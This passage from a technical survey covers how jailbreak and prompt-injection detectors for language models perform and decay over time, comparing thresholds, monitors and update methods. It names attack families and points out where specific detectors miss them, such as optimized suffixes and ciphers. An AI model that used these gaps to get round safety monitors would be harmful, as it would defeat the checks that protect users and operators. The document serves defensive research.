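How many of the alarms are real depends on how common attacks are. Lin and colleagues found that 1.75% of the prompts in ToxicChat were jailbreaks. At that share, a million benign prompts would arrive with about 17,800 attacks. The table uses MTK's average detection rate over the twelve attack families, and compares the Dolly threshold with one set on about 1,000 ToxicChat prompts:

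| Host model | Threshold set on | False alarms | Attacks caught | Alarms that are real |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama-2-7B | Dolly | 236,000 | 17,200 | 7% |
| Llama-2-7B | ToxicChat | 54,000 | 10,200 | 16% |
| Llama-3-8B | Dolly | 116,000 | 16,600 | 13% |
| Llama-3-8B | ToxicChat | 32,000 | 13,200 | 29% |

Even with the better threshold, most alarms are false, and a stricter budget doesn't necessarily help. With a 1% budget on Llama-2, MTK would raise 14,000 false alarms and catch only 2,200 attacks. About 14% of its alarms would be real, a slightly smaller share than with a 5% budget. By comparison, the system that Cunningham and colleagues ran on Anthropic's traffic flagged about 500 prompts per million.

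The attack share is the least certain number here. It comes from two weeks of traffic to a free demonstration, where people may have been unusually keen to test the model's limits. If attacks were ten times rarer, fewer than 1% of MTK's alarms on Llama-2 at the Dolly threshold would be for real attacks.

### Attacks missed after recalibration

Setting the threshold on real prompts brought MTK's false positive rate back to between 3.2% and 5.4%, but average detection fell from 96.5% to 57.0% on Llama-2 and from 93.3% to 74.2% on Llama-3. Much of the earlier detection had depended on a threshold so low that it also flagged a large share of ordinary prompts.

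The losses were very uneven. Each cell gives MTK's AUROC for a family, followed by its detection rate at the new threshold:

| Attack family | Llama-2-7B | Llama-3-8B | Mistral-7B | Vicuna-7B |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| SAA (template and optimized suffix) | 0.94 / 11% | 0.92 / 0.2% | 0.98 / 100% | 0.85 / 3% |
| Zulu (translation) | 0.90 / 3% | 0.98 / 75% | 0.96 / 69% | 0.87 / 11% |
| AutoDAN (evolved templates) | 0.97 / 94% | 0.98 / 96% | 0.93 / 11% | 0.96 / 74% |
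| DrAttack (decomposition) | 0.92 / 58% | 0.96 / 86% | 0.93 / 12% | 0.96 / 79% |
| PAIR (attacker model) | 0.94 / 77% | 0.96 / 83% | 0.98 / 91% | 0.94 / 73% |
| Mean of all twelve | 0.94 / 57% | 0.96 / 74% | 0.94 / 61% | 0.91 / 55% |

These gaps are larger than the earlier numerical example would suggest. If benign and SAA scores on Llama-2 followed normal distributions with equal spread, an AUROC of 0.94 would give a detection rate of about 73%. The actual rate was 11% because SAA scores were bunched just below the threshold. Lowering the threshold until the false positive rate rose from 5.4% to 7.6% increased SAA detection to 100%. A threshold calculated from a different sample of benign prompts could therefore catch nearly all of these attacks or almost none.

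All the SAA prompts in MTK's published test data make the same underlying request, so the team built 850 new ones with different requests. MTK still caught only 11% on Llama-2 and 0.7% on Llama-3. When the team removed the suffixes, MTK caught 94% and 97%, so the suffixes were hiding requests that MTK could otherwise detect.

The other detectors had similar gaps. In 11 of the 16 combinations of internal detector and host model, at least one sizable family had an AUROC of 0.85 or more but a detection rate below 20%. Excluding SAA, nine combinations still had such a family, and in eight of those, Zulu was one. With a 1% budget, the highest average detection rate for any internal detector was 41.6%.

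Adjusting the threshold could not have fixed some misses. HiddenDetect's AUROC for SAA on Llama-3 was 0.09, so it nearly always scored these attacks below benign prompts. Windowed perplexity had a mean AUROC below 0.6 on every model, but it caught every SAA prompt on three of the four models even with a 1% budget. A detector with a poor average can therefore be worth keeping for one attack family.

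These detection rates count attack prompts, whether or not they would have worked. The team checked 40 responses that an automated judge had classified as harmful and found that only three gave harmful information someone could act on. The missed prompts may therefore have done much less damage than one would infer from the rates.

### Replacing stored examples

MTK's results also depend on which examples it stores. The team repeated the evaluation with 50 random seeds, which determine the stored examples, the sampled attacks and the isolation forest's randomness. On Mistral, SAA detection ranged from 0% to 100%, even when the team changed only the stored examples. The seeds in MTK's released code gave the highest mean AUROC on three models and the second highest on Llama-2, so a typical set of examples would perform worse than the released one.

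To find out whether particular examples cause particular gaps, the team replaced 200 of the 800 stored malicious examples with prompts built like SAA attacks. None of these appeared in the test. As a control, they replaced the same 200 with ordinary harmful requests. They refitted the isolation forest and reset the threshold each time. Each cell gives the detection rate for SAA, followed by the average for the other eleven families:

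| Stored malicious examples | Llama-2-7B | Llama-3-8B | Mistral-7B | Vicuna-7B |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Original | 4% / 61% | 0.2% / 79% | 44% / 47% | 1% / 56% |
| 200 replaced with ordinary requests | 0% / 56% | 0.2% / 79% | 36% / 42% | 0.9% / 56% |
| 200 replaced with SAA-like prompts | 71% / 56% | 100% / 73% | 32% / 10% | 100% / 49% |

The new examples clearly caused the improvement on three models, because the control produced none. MTK's formula may explain this, since SAA prompts on those models originally had fewer malicious examples nearby than benign prompts did. Suppose an SAA prompt's ten nearest neighbors are all benign, so their average rank is 5.5. If the engineer stores 200 SAA-like examples that are all nearer to the prompt, that average rises to 205.5 and the prompt stands out.

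Detection of the other families also fell. On Llama-2, it fell about as much in the control, so the SAA-like prompts probably didn't cause the drop. On Llama-3 and Vicuna, it barely fell in the control, so the content of the new examples must have mattered. On Mistral, detection of the other families dropped from 47% to 10% after the update, and SAA detection fell too. The replacement changed the scores of benign prompts and therefore the threshold. It also removed examples that may have helped detect other attacks. The experiment doesn't separate these causes.

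Small irregularities in the stored data can affect detection. Three of the malicious examples stored for Llama-2 were formatting errors that happened to lie close to SAA prompts. Across the 50 seeds, MTK ranked SAA attacks better when its examples included more of these errors (correlation 0.83). Replacing these errors with ordinary malicious examples lowered the AUROC for SAA.

### Consequences for updates

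Adding examples of a new attack to a detector like MTK can raise or lower overall detection, depending on how common the attack is. On Vicuna, the SAA-like examples raised SAA detection by about 99 percentage points and lowered detection of the other families by about seven. If those other families are equally common, overall detection improves only when SAA makes up more than about 7% of attacks on Vicuna, or about 5.5% on Llama-3. An engineer who tested the updated detector only on the new attack would see complete success on both models and miss the losses on other families, so each update calls for a new threshold and another test on every older family.

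The team always replaced old examples with new ones, keeping the total at 1,600. Adding new examples without removing the old ones might do less harm, but they didn't test this.

A new threshold is cheaper than a new reference set because it needs only benign prompts. Berlin (2026), in *Full-range Binary Classifier Calibration for Stable Model Updates in Production*, gives a rule for how many:

$$n \approx \frac{4}{r^2 p}$$

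Here $p$ is the target false positive rate and $r$ is the acceptable relative error, with roughly 95% confidence. For a 1% target and a relative error of up to 25%, the engineer needs 6,400 benign prompts. With 200 prompts and a 5% target, the true rate could be anywhere from about 2% to 8%. A 1% target needs 1,000 prompts for the same relative error. Any difference between the calibration prompts and real traffic adds further error, which more prompts from the same source wouldn't reduce.

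*SpecGuard*, a 2026 paper on detecting backdoors (hidden triggers planted in a model), supports trying a new threshold before replacing the detector. Scores for normal prompts differed between chat, mathematics, coding and summarization, but triggered prompts still stood out in all four. Setting the threshold on representative traffic was enough to correct for the difference.

### Kind of traffic and age of traffic

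*Beyond AUROC* measures how sensitive detectors are to a change in benign prompts, not how much they decay over months. ToxicChat and Dolly are almost the same age and differ mainly in the kind of prompts they contain. Lin and colleagues took the ToxicChat prompts from March 30 to April 12, 2023, and Dolly was finished by April 18, when Tech Brew wrote about it. WildChat covers a longer period, from April 2023 to May 2024 in the version that *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions* (2026) describes, but Tehabsim and colleagues don't break down their results by month or order the attack families by date.

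The evidence is less clear on how much benign traffic to a single product changes over time. Berlin, who works on AI security at Cisco, considers it comparatively stable and expects attacks to change much faster. But in *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction* (Khilar, 2026), a monitor for coordinated groups of accounts, with thresholds set on early weeks of WildChat, raised false alarms in 12% of later weeks instead of the intended 1%.

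Anthropic's results are more encouraging. Cunningham and colleagues set the thresholds of several text classifiers to flag 0.1% of WildChat, and the resulting systems refused between 0.036% and 0.073% of production traffic. WildChat contains real conversations with an older, different chatbot, but it was evidently good enough for setting thresholds that kept false alarms below 0.1%. Because the systems refused less traffic than planned, they may have missed some attacks that thresholds with a 0.1% refusal rate would have caught.

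## Noticing new attacks and updating the defense

A missed jailbreak raises no alarm, so a company may not know for months that its detector has a gap. Malware researchers face the same problem and have developed ways to detect early when a classifier is becoming less accurate.

### Rejecting predictions that fit past data poorly

One way to notice new attacks is to check whether each new program resembles the classifier's training data. *Transcend* (Jordaney, Sharad and colleagues, 2017) compared programs seen after deployment with the training data so that engineers could replace a classifier before it started making consistently poor decisions. Barbero and colleagues developed the idea into a faster system called Transcendent, which rejects any prediction that fits past data poorly and leaves the program for an analyst or another test.

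Both systems rely on conformal p-values. A conformal p-value is the share of past examples that are at least as unusual as the new one. The engineer first chooses a measure of unusualness, such as the distance from the average of a class. The system calculates this measure, $\alpha_i$, for $n$ past examples of the class that the classifier predicted, and compares them with the new example's value, $\alpha_{\text{new}}$:

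$$p = \frac{|\{i : \alpha_i \ge \alpha_{\text{new}}\}|}{n}$$

Suppose a detector classifies a new prompt as benign, and nine earlier benign prompts lie at distances of 1, 2, 2, 3, 3, 4, 5, 6 and 8 from the benign mean. If the new prompt is at a distance of 5, three of the nine are at least as far away, so $p$ = 3/9 = 0.33 and the prompt looks ordinary. If it is at a distance of 9, none are, so $p$ = 0 and the system rejects the prediction.

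If new benign prompts resemble the old ones, a threshold of 0.05 rejects about 5% of them. A much higher rejection rate is a sign that the traffic has changed, and engineers can measure the rate without labeling any prompts.

Barbero and colleagues trained Drebin on apps from 2014 and tested it on apps from the next four years. They chose rejection thresholds that gave the best F1 on accepted predictions while rejecting less than 15% of the calibration apps. AUT was 0.48 without rejection. In the best version that used p-values alone, ten classifiers voted on whether to accept each prediction, and AUT for the accepted predictions was 0.95. When the team used the classifiers' probability estimates to decide what to reject, AUT was only 0.53, which suggests that a classifier's confidence is a poor guide to its mistakes once its training data is out of date.

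Part of this improvement comes from leaving out the hard cases, which someone still has to handle. In two other versions, the F1 of the rejected predictions was zero, so the classifier would have missed all of the rejected malware. But F1 doesn't count benign apps that the classifier labels correctly, so the system may also have rejected many of those unnecessarily.

Transcendent rejected about 26 a day on average from a small stream of apps, or about a fifth of them. This workload seems manageable, since Barbero and colleagues cite an estimate that a typical company can label 80 samples a day. But a chat service that received a million prompts a day and rejected a fifth of them would need 200,000 reviews a day.

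### Active learning

Analysts can label only a small share of traffic, so it matters which samples they see. In active learning, the system selects the samples whose labels should improve the classifier most, often those whose classification is least certain. Analysts label these samples, and engineers add them to the training data. In the toy model, the midpoint between harmful and harmless scores was 3.7, so a prompt with a score of 3.6 would go to an analyst and one with a score of 1.2 would not.

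*REPLICANT* (McFadden, Tsingenopoulos and colleagues, 2026) updated seven Android malware classifiers with 400 such samples a month. The classifiers' average F1 over three years was 0.50, compared with 0.27 without updates. That is a large gain for about 13 labels a day, but 0.50 is still low.

The danger in jailbreak detection is a new attack family that the detector confidently classifies as benign. CodeAttack, which suppressed both the harmfulness and refusal signals on Llama-3.1-8B, could be such a family. Analysts might never see these attacks unless the company also labeled a random sample of prompts.

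### Persist-3

*Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources* applies conformal p-values to a stream of jailbreaks. Its method, Persist-3, raises an alarm when recent attacks don't match any known source (an attack method used on a particular host model).

For each prompt, Persist-3 takes the host model's activations and compresses them to at most 32 numbers. It then calculates the squared Mahalanobis distance $S_k(x)$ between the prompt and the average of each known source $k$. It converts this distance into a p-value by comparing it with the distances $R_{k,i}$ of $n_k$ calibration attacks from the same source:

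$$p_k(x) = \frac{1 + |\{i : R_{k,i} \ge S_k(x)\}|}{n_k + 1}$$

Adding 1 to the top and bottom keeps the p-value above zero, so that Persist-3 can take its logarithm. It averages $-\log p_k$ over the last ten prompts, which gives the evidence against each source, and keeps the smallest of these averages:

$$C_t = \min_k \; \frac{1}{10} \sum_{r=t-9}^{t} -\log p_k(X_r)$$

A high $C_t$ means that even the best-matching known source fits the last ten prompts poorly. Persist-3 raises an alarm when $C_t$ is at or above a threshold for three prompts in a row. The researchers set the threshold using only known attacks. In the main test it was 2.56, which corresponds to a typical p-value of about 0.08.

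Here are three hypothetical windows of ten prompts each, for a monitor whose only known attack sources are role-play and GCG. Attacks from a known source average about 1 when measured against that source.

| Last ten prompts | Evidence against role-play | Evidence against GCG | $C_t$ |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Ten role-play attacks | 1.0 | 4.5 | 1.0 |
| Ten attacks from a new family | 3.2 | 4.0 | 3.2 |
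| Five role-play and five GCG attacks | 2.75 | 2.75 | 2.75 |

The ten role-play attacks don't trigger an alarm, because one known source explains them. The new family exceeds the threshold, as it should, but so does the mixture of role-play and GCG, which contains nothing new.

#### How often it detects a new source

The researchers tested Persist-3 with 11 attack sources and four host models, holding out one source at a time. Each test stream contained 500 attacks from a known source followed by 500 from the held-out one. Persist-3 detected the new source in 45.8% of these streams. SR-DKW, a rival method that accumulates evidence from the start of the stream, detected it in 64.8%. Neither method raised a false alarm on 1,835 streams from a single known source.

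SR-DKW's longer memory accounts for much of its lead. Its detection rate fell to 0.377 when it could use only the last ten prompts. But a long memory can cause more false alarms as a stream gets longer. In a separate test with different thresholds, SR-DKW raised no false alarms on streams of 40 prompts but raised them on 14.8% of streams of 1,000. Persist-3 raised them on 1.0% of the longer streams.

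New sources were hardest to detect when they resembled a known one. Across the 11 sources, the detection rate correlated at 0.98 with how far the evidence against the closest known source exceeded the threshold. Missing a new attack that resembles a known one may matter less if the existing defense already catches it, but similar activations don't guarantee that.

The researchers also replayed recorded attacks on Llama-2-7B to see how much a monitor would add to an existing defense. After an alarm, the system sent every later prompt in the stream to stricter review. MTK alone blocked 39.7% of the attacks that had originally succeeded. Adding the Persist-3 monitor raised the share blocked or sent to review to 47.1%, while adding SR-DKW instead raised it to 49.7%. For the guardrail Prompt Guard 2, the share rose from 30.4% to 37.4% with Persist-3 and 40.0% with SR-DKW.

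These gains depend on the assumption that the stricter review stops every harmful answer. They also can't be negative, because an extra trigger never unblocks an attack. The number of extra escalations required is more informative. Every 100 of them caught only five to eight successful attacks.

#### One source at a time

Persist-3 assumes that a stream contains attacks from one source at a time, with occasional switches. If attackers in the imaginary example switch once from role-play to GCG, only one window contains five attacks of each kind, so the three-in-a-row rule prevents an alarm. If they switch back and forth every five prompts, every full window contains five of each, so $C_t$ stays at 2.75 and Persist-3 raises a false alarm.

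The same thing happened in a stress test. Persist-3 raised false alarms on 61% of streams that switched between known sources every five prompts, compared with 2.7% of streams that switched every 40. Mixing can also hide a new source. When new and known attacks alternated in runs of three, Persist-3 detected only 8% of the new runs, compared with 45% when they alternated in runs of 12.

A large chat service receives attacks from many people at once, so it would probably have to monitor each account separately. It would also have to handle benign prompts, which the test streams don't include. Like a new attack, a benign prompt doesn't match any known attack source, so Persist-3 could flag normal traffic as a new attack. The company could filter out benign prompts first, but if the filter misclassified a new attack as benign, it would remove the prompts Persist-3 needs to detect that attack.

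### Testing a batch of mixed traffic

A two-sample test checks whether a batch of recent prompts, with attacks and benign prompts mixed together, is likely to come from the same distribution as a reference set.

Suppose benign prompts have scores with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, while attacks from a new family have a mean of 1. A threshold with a 1% false positive rate catches only about 9% of these attacks. But if they make up 10% of a batch of 1,000 prompts, the batch's mean score rises by 0.1, about three times its standard error of 0.03, which is fairly strong evidence that something has changed.

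The main difficulty is that other prompts dilute the attacks. If attacks make up 1% of the batch instead of 10%, the mean rises by only 0.01, and the engineer needs 100,000 prompts for equally strong evidence.

*Adaptive and interpretable two-sample test as a batch-level tool for AI safety* proposes a more flexible test that needs only attack-free reference data. The test checks for differences in the host model's activations and identifies the features that account for them. On a collection of jailbreaks for Llama 3, it detected attacks significantly better than standard two-sample tests.

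The features also split the jailbreaks into two groups, those that surround the request with elaborate scaffolding and those that make the request directly. The groups differed from benign prompts along nearly perpendicular directions, which is further evidence against relying on a single refusal direction.

A company that used its own past traffic as the reference would need to be confident that the traffic contained no attacks. If the new jailbreak were already common in the reference, the reference and current samples would look alike. A positive result doesn't prove that an attack has begun, because benign traffic changes too. Someone would still have to read the prompts behind the difference.

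### Ways to update a defense

Once engineers have confirmed a new attack, they can retrain a probe, add stored examples, write new rules or generate training data from a few examples. *GAVEL* (Rozenfeld, Pankajakshan et al., 2026) tested rules over activation patterns, and *Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael et al., 2024) tested updates from as little as one example per attack strategy. The table compares these two methods with retraining a probe and adding stored examples to MTK.

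| Update | Labels needed | Delay | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrain a probe | Recent attacks and benign prompts, perhaps hundreds a month | Mostly the time to find and label them | Wrong labels teach the probe to miss attacks |
| Add stored examples | Examples of the new attack, 200 in the MTK experiment | Short, but the defense needs a new threshold and new tests | Detection of other families may fall |
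| Add or change a rule | None if the rule uses existing elements, about 300 short texts for each new element | Almost none for a rule, a training run for a new element | Ordinary conversations may match the rule |
| Generate variants of a few examples | One or more confirmed attacks per strategy | Time to generate the variants and train on them | Attackers may adapt in ways the variants don't cover |

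Self-training avoids the labeling, but its results are mixed. Barbero and colleagues tested DroidEvolver, an Android malware detector that learns from its own predictions. It held steady for most of a two-year test but deteriorated in the last four months because the labels it generated had become unreliable. Self-training worked better on the 2023 jailbreaks, though not for the trained head on a frozen model. Active monitoring could also supply some labels without human reviewers.

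#### Rules over activation patterns

GAVEL divides harmful behavior into parts that Rozenfeld and colleagues call cognitive elements, such as making a threat or telling someone to click a link. The team used GPT-4.1 to write short texts illustrating each of 23 elements. They told the host model to think about the element while revising each text and recorded its activations as it wrote. They then trained a small neural network to recognize the elements from these activations.

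Operators combine the elements into rules. The rule for phishing applies when the model is creating content and also tells someone to click or provide something, or deals with personal information. An operator who finds this too broad can remove one of the conditions without retraining the network. The system also records which elements triggered an alarm, so analysts can see why it occurred.

On nine kinds of misuse with Mistral-7B, GAVEL had an average AUROC of 0.99 and raised almost no false alarms on harmless conversations about similar topics. A classifier trained on whole categories of misuse had an average AUROC of 0.97 and a false positive rate of 7%.

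GAVEL did less well on everyday chat, with a false positive rate of 8.8% on the UltraChat collection. Some of its rules may be too broad. For example, one applies whenever the model creates content and electoral politics comes up. Long chats also had more chances to match a rule by accident, because in most of the experiments an element counted if it appeared anywhere in the conversation.

Rozenfeld and colleagues tested GAVEL on kinds of misuse rather than families of jailbreaks. A rule might still work against a new jailbreak, because the model has to produce the harmful content however the user phrases the request. GAVEL also worked about as well in Spanish and Mandarin as in English in their tests, although the example texts were all in English. But an attacker could try to get harmful output without activating the relevant elements, which the team left to future research. SC Media's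 *New AI security approach analyzes model internals* (July 2026) still described GAVEL as a research project.

#### Learning from one example

Peng and colleagues studied six attack strategies, including PAIR, ciphers and multi-turn escalation. They gave a language model examples of each strategy and had it write 1,000 variants with different harmful requests. They then used the variants to update five text-based defenses.

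Fine-tuning a separate guard model worked best. Fine-tuning on one original example per strategy reduced the attack success rate by 99.6% for the same strategies and by 93.6% for altered versions. For instance, the original cipher attacks used a Caesar cipher or ASCII codes, and the altered ones used Morse code. The guard model's refusal rate on ordinary WildChat prompts rose only slightly.

The defense most like a probe was a logistic regression on text embeddings, vectors that represent a prompt's meaning. It lost more of its effectiveness on altered attacks than the guard model did. This suggests that a linear probe might also generalize poorly from so few examples, although a probe uses the host model's activations instead of text embeddings.

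The number of variants mattered much more than the ability of the model that wrote them, so the method is cheap to scale up. But it still depends on finding the first example. Peng and colleagues assume that a company can identify successful jailbreaks afterward by analyzing its model's replies.

### A guardrail that revised itself six times

Sangfor's guardrail, whose early-2026 blind spots are described above, is also the best example of regular updates in a working product. In August 2026, Ming and colleagues reported on six rounds of automated revision. The guardrail classifies text, so the results apply only indirectly to defenses that read activations.

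Staff find new jailbreak techniques through customer feedback, internal testing and published research. To find unreported harmful topics, the system searches for conversations far from anything in the training data and alerts staff when at least 30 of them form a cluster. A person must confirm every threat before an update begins.

The staff then provide a description and at least 30 examples. Language models use these to generate about 4,000 harmful and benign samples, and the system checks their labels. It keeps every sample that the current guardrail misclassifies or classifies with low confidence, along with some of the easier ones. In two tests, F1 was about 9 points lower without the easier samples.

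In each round, the system trains a new model on all the data kept so far, which helps preserve what earlier versions learned. It deploys the model if its F1 on the new threat is at least 0.95 and its F1 on every earlier threat has fallen by no more than 5 points. Otherwise, it trains the model further or generates new data. After two failures, it passes the threat to staff.

| Round | Threat | F1 before the round | F1 after the round | F1 after round six |
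|---:|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | Rewriting in classical Chinese | 0.73 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| 2 | Misinformation about territorial sovereignty | 0.25 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| 3 | Misinformation that could cause physical harm | 0.70 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| 4 | Help with gambling | 0.60 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| 5 | Role-play framing | 0.87 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| 6 | Mathematical and symbolic disguise | 0.69 | 0.97 | 0.97 |

The guardrail still detected earlier threats well after later updates, but it improved only modestly on threats it hadn't yet trained on. Five rounds of training on other threats raised F1 on symbolic disguise from 0.58 to 0.69, and a round of training on symbolic disguise itself raised it to 0.97. Scores on six general safety benchmarks stayed about the same or improved.

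Updating also reduced false alarms. On role-play, the false positive rate fell from 67% to 2% with no loss of detection. The training data for that round included benign requests in role-play form, so the guardrail could learn that the form itself isn't harmful.

A round took 16 to 24 hours, including about two hours of human work. The company's older manual process took 40 to 90 hours. These figures don't include the time before anyone noticed the threat. From April to June, the system dealt with 14 of 15 threats. It failed on an attack in a language with little available training data, because the models that generated the samples were weak in that language.

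Sangfor employees co-wrote the study, and most of the test prompts for the six threats came from the company's own traffic. The final version also had F1 scores of 0.92 to 0.97 on recreations of three published attacks, so the improvement isn't limited to prompts from Sangfor's customers.

Ming and colleagues also tested AdaptiveGuard, which updates itself when it receives unusual prompts. It adapted to the jailbreak techniques, but it never flagged the two kinds of misinformation as new because they looked like ordinary text. Any method that looks for unusual prompts, including one based on p-values, could also miss attacks that look like ordinary text.

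An engineer could run similar generated samples through a host model and train a probe on the activations. This would probably be faster than retraining a guardrail, but it would help only if the activations separate the new attack from benign prompts.

### Drift and deliberate evasion

A defense that keeps up with popular new attacks may still be easy for someone who studies it to defeat. McFadden and colleagues studied malware detection over three years and found that adapting to drift and resisting deliberate evasion were largely separate problems.

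Regular updates with newly labeled samples recovered much of the performance that the classifiers had lost to drift, but barely reduced the success of an automated attacker that had learned to evade the original classifiers. Training on evasive samples stopped almost all of the attacks but did little to slow the decay. These hardened classifiers lost some of their resistance when the team later updated them with ordinary new samples.

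The classifiers did well on both measures only when the regular updates included new samples and evasive ones. This result may be optimistic, because the automated attacker used the same strategy throughout the three years, while a real attacker could adapt to each update.

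## How to evaluate a defense honestly over time

To find out how long a jailbreak defense keeps working, an engineer can pick a past date, build the defense using only what was available by then, and test it on later attacks. *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026), a review of methods, requires this kind of split for any claim about future performance. It adds that data collected at a single point in time can't reveal drift, however researchers split it.

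Pendlebury and colleagues expected their malware evaluation method to work in other areas of security if researchers had large collections of timestamped samples, a realistic estimate of how common attacks are, and enough detail to rebuild the systems under test. Several developers of jailbreak defenses have released their code, but timestamped attacks are still scarce and estimates of how common jailbreak attacks are remain poor.

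### The malware constraints applied to jailbreaks

Each of the three malware constraints has a counterpart for jailbreak defenses, but none carries over perfectly:

| Malware constraint | Version for jailbreak defenses | Where the analogy fails |
|---|---|---|
| C1: training data are older than test data | Everything that shaped the defense is older than every test prompt | Attack dates are uncertain, and the host model may have learned from later text |
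| C2: both classes come from the same period | Benign prompts come from the same months as the attacks | The two usually come from different websites or services |
| C3: the test has a realistic share of malware | The test has a realistic share of attacks and of each attack family | Only companies with large chat services could measure these shares |

Jailbreaks are hard to date because anyone can copy and repost them, and people may use them for months before a paper describes them or their votes peak. An engineer can allow for this by leaving out attacks that first appeared within a month of the cutoff, then repeating the analysis with every date moved three months earlier. If the result changes much, the dates aren't accurate enough to support it.

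Old attacks also stay in use, so each prompt needs two dates, one for when its family first appeared publicly and one for the prompt itself. Suppose the cutoff is June 30, 2023. A role-play prompt posted that November is a new example of a known family, while a GCG suffix from the same month belongs to a new family, which first appeared in July. *JailbreaksOverTime* mostly tests new examples of known families. *AndroTruth* does this for malware by keeping the families the same on both sides of its split.

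The two kinds can differ greatly in difficulty. *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* (2026) tested detectors of network attacks on both. On known attack types, a random forest detected 100% of attacks when the traffic was split randomly into training and test data, and 99.5% when the test traffic came later than the training traffic. On attack types left out of training, it averaged 76% with the random split and 70% with the split by time. The later traffic came from the same recordings as the earlier traffic, so months of change would probably have a larger effect.

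The best public estimates of the share of prompts that are jailbreaks differ. About 1.75% of ToxicChat prompts were jailbreaks. Piet and colleagues found 54 among roughly 19,700 WildChat prompts, or 0.27%, but they checked only prompts that drew a harmful-looking answer, so the true share may be higher. Jailbreaks make up about 17% of their finished dataset.

Detection rate and false positive rate don't depend on this share, so an engineer can measure both on as many attacks as possible and then calculate precision for any share $\pi$:

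$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi \cdot \mathrm{TPR}}{\pi \cdot \mathrm{TPR} + (1-\pi) \cdot \mathrm{FPR}}$$

If a defense detects 95% of attacks and wrongly flags 1% of harmless prompts, 95% of its alarms are real when attacks make up 17% of prompts. That share falls to 63% when attacks make up 1.75% of prompts, and to about 21% when they make up 0.27%.

### A protocol in nine steps

Parts of this protocol are established practice in malware or jailbreak research. The rest are proposals that extend the same principle to defenses that read activations, and no published study appears to have tried them all together.

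1. **Date every attack.** Record when the family first appeared in public and when the individual prompt did. Malware researchers routinely date individual samples. Dating families as well is a proposal.

2. **Choose a freeze date and fix the whole defense on it.** This includes the activation direction or probe weights, the layer, the token position, the reference set, the threshold and the prompt template. To choose a layer, hold back the last month or two before the freeze date and see which layer does best there. Kan and colleagues tune malware classifiers this way, on a later slice of the training period. Using older data for training is established practice, but extending the rule to layers, directions and stored examples is a proposal.

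3. **Choose a host model that was finished before the test period, and keep it unchanged.** This is a proposal. Recording the exact version is already standard advice. Evertz, Risse and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing Shadows*, found that a model's robustness to jailbreaks varied with its version and its quantization, even under the same name.

4. **Collect benign prompts from the same months as the attacks.** This is established practice. They should also come from the service where the defense would run, or one like it.

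5. **Set the threshold before the freeze date, then measure false alarms in every later month.** Use a fixed budget, such as 1%. Tehabsim and colleagues recommend reporting the false positive rate on realistic traffic, but many researchers still set the threshold on the benign prompts they use for testing. Liu (2026), in *Passing the Test You Trained On*, did so and noted that it favors the detectors. As a proposal, also report the detection rate with a threshold reset each month. The difference shows how much an engineer could recover with benign prompts alone, although the second figure describes an updated defense.

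6. **Estimate the share of attacks and the mix of families.** The first is established practice, and the second is a proposal. Where the shares are unknown, calculate results for several plausible values.

7. **Report detection for each month and each family before calculating AUT.** Monthly results and AUT are standard for malware, and Tehabsim and colleagues recommend results by family for jailbreaks. Combining the two is a proposal. Count separately the attacks that draw a harmful answer from the host model, because missing an attack that no longer works does little damage.

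8. **Run controls that distinguish an outdated defense from harder attacks.** Some of these are established and some are proposals, as explained below.

9. **Repeat the test with other freeze dates.** Chow and colleagues already recommend this for malware. *Interpretable Cyber-Physical Attack Detection in Smart Grids* (2026) shows why. A single split by date gave its detector a score of 0.80, but eight splits at different dates gave an average of 0.88, with a standard deviation of 0.06.

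### Overlap between training and test data

A freeze date doesn't help if the test contains the same material as the training data. Liu checked for this in fifteen prompt injection detectors, which read text instead of activations. The detectors had to find malicious instructions inside emails, tables and the output of software tools.

With a false positive rate of 1%, the detector PIGuard caught 95.1% of the injections in the BIPIA benchmark, more than any other detector. On AgentDojo, a benchmark of AI agents using tools, it caught 2.1%. An earlier evaluation had concluded from BIPIA that PIGuard was effective against this kind of attack.

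Liu searched PIGuard's published training data and found 1,116 complete BIPIA inputs, including 65 of the 75 text attacks in BIPIA's training half but none of the attacks in its test half. Leaving the training half out of the evaluation lowered PIGuard's score only from 97.9% to 95.1%. Removing exact copies barely made the test harder because the two halves came from the same source and used the same kinds of documents.

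Another comparison suggests that the format of the training examples mattered more than the wording of the attacks. PIGuard's training data also included 53 of the 62 attacks in a third collection, InjecAgent, but only as short prompts. When Liu placed all 62 inside tool output, PIGuard caught 52.1% of the cases that used attacks from its training data and 55.8% of the cases that used the other nine. This comparison is rough because nine attacks is a small sample. Liu's search found no attacks from any of the benchmarks in the training data of the Horizon-Labs detector, which did best on both agent benchmarks, but its developers had trained it on injections in a similar format.

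An engineer testing a jailbreak defense should therefore keep all the jailbreaks from one source, such as a batch written by a script or a language model, on the same side of the freeze date. Searching for copies is still worthwhile and needs little computation. Liu searched for the first 80 characters of each BIPIA attack, ignoring capitalization and spacing. This kind of search misses paraphrases, so it gives only a minimum for the overlap.

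### The leak through the host model

Even a perfect search of a detector's training data can't rule out overlap with the test attacks, because the host model's training data may also contain them. If an engineer fits a probe using only attacks from early 2023 but the host model dates from 2024, the model's activations may already reflect later jailbreaks.

The main detector in *JailbreaksOverTime* uses Llama-3.2-3B, which was probably pretrained on some of the paper's jailbreaks. The attacks run from February to December 2023 and come from a public website and public forums. According to Meta's *LLaMA 3.2 1B* model card, which also covers the 3B version, the pretraining data come from public online sources and end in December 2023. Meta also trained the model to imitate the outputs of larger Llama 3.1 models and used adversarial prompts in its safety training, so jailbreaks could have influenced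 it in other ways.

This is an inference from dates. There is no direct evidence that Llama 3.2 learned from any particular exploit in the dataset. Evertz and colleagues classify leakage as "likely present" when the test data were online before the cutoff of a model trained on web-scale data.

If the leak exists, it probably makes the measured decay too small. A model trained on hundreds of DAN-style prompts, and on forum posts about them, may represent them all in a similar way. A probe fitted to February's exploits could then detect November's by using a similarity that no model available in February had learned. Missed attacks might have risen more steeply over the nine months with a host model from early 2023.

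*SkinAdvisor* (2026) describes this kind of leak in a system that forecast sales of cosmetic items in a video game. The developers had split the sales data correctly by date, but one component had learned from player activity recorded after the items went on sale, and popular items had changed that activity. The usual checks missed the problem because no sales figures had leaked. The developers fixed it by using only versions of the component available at the time of each forecast.

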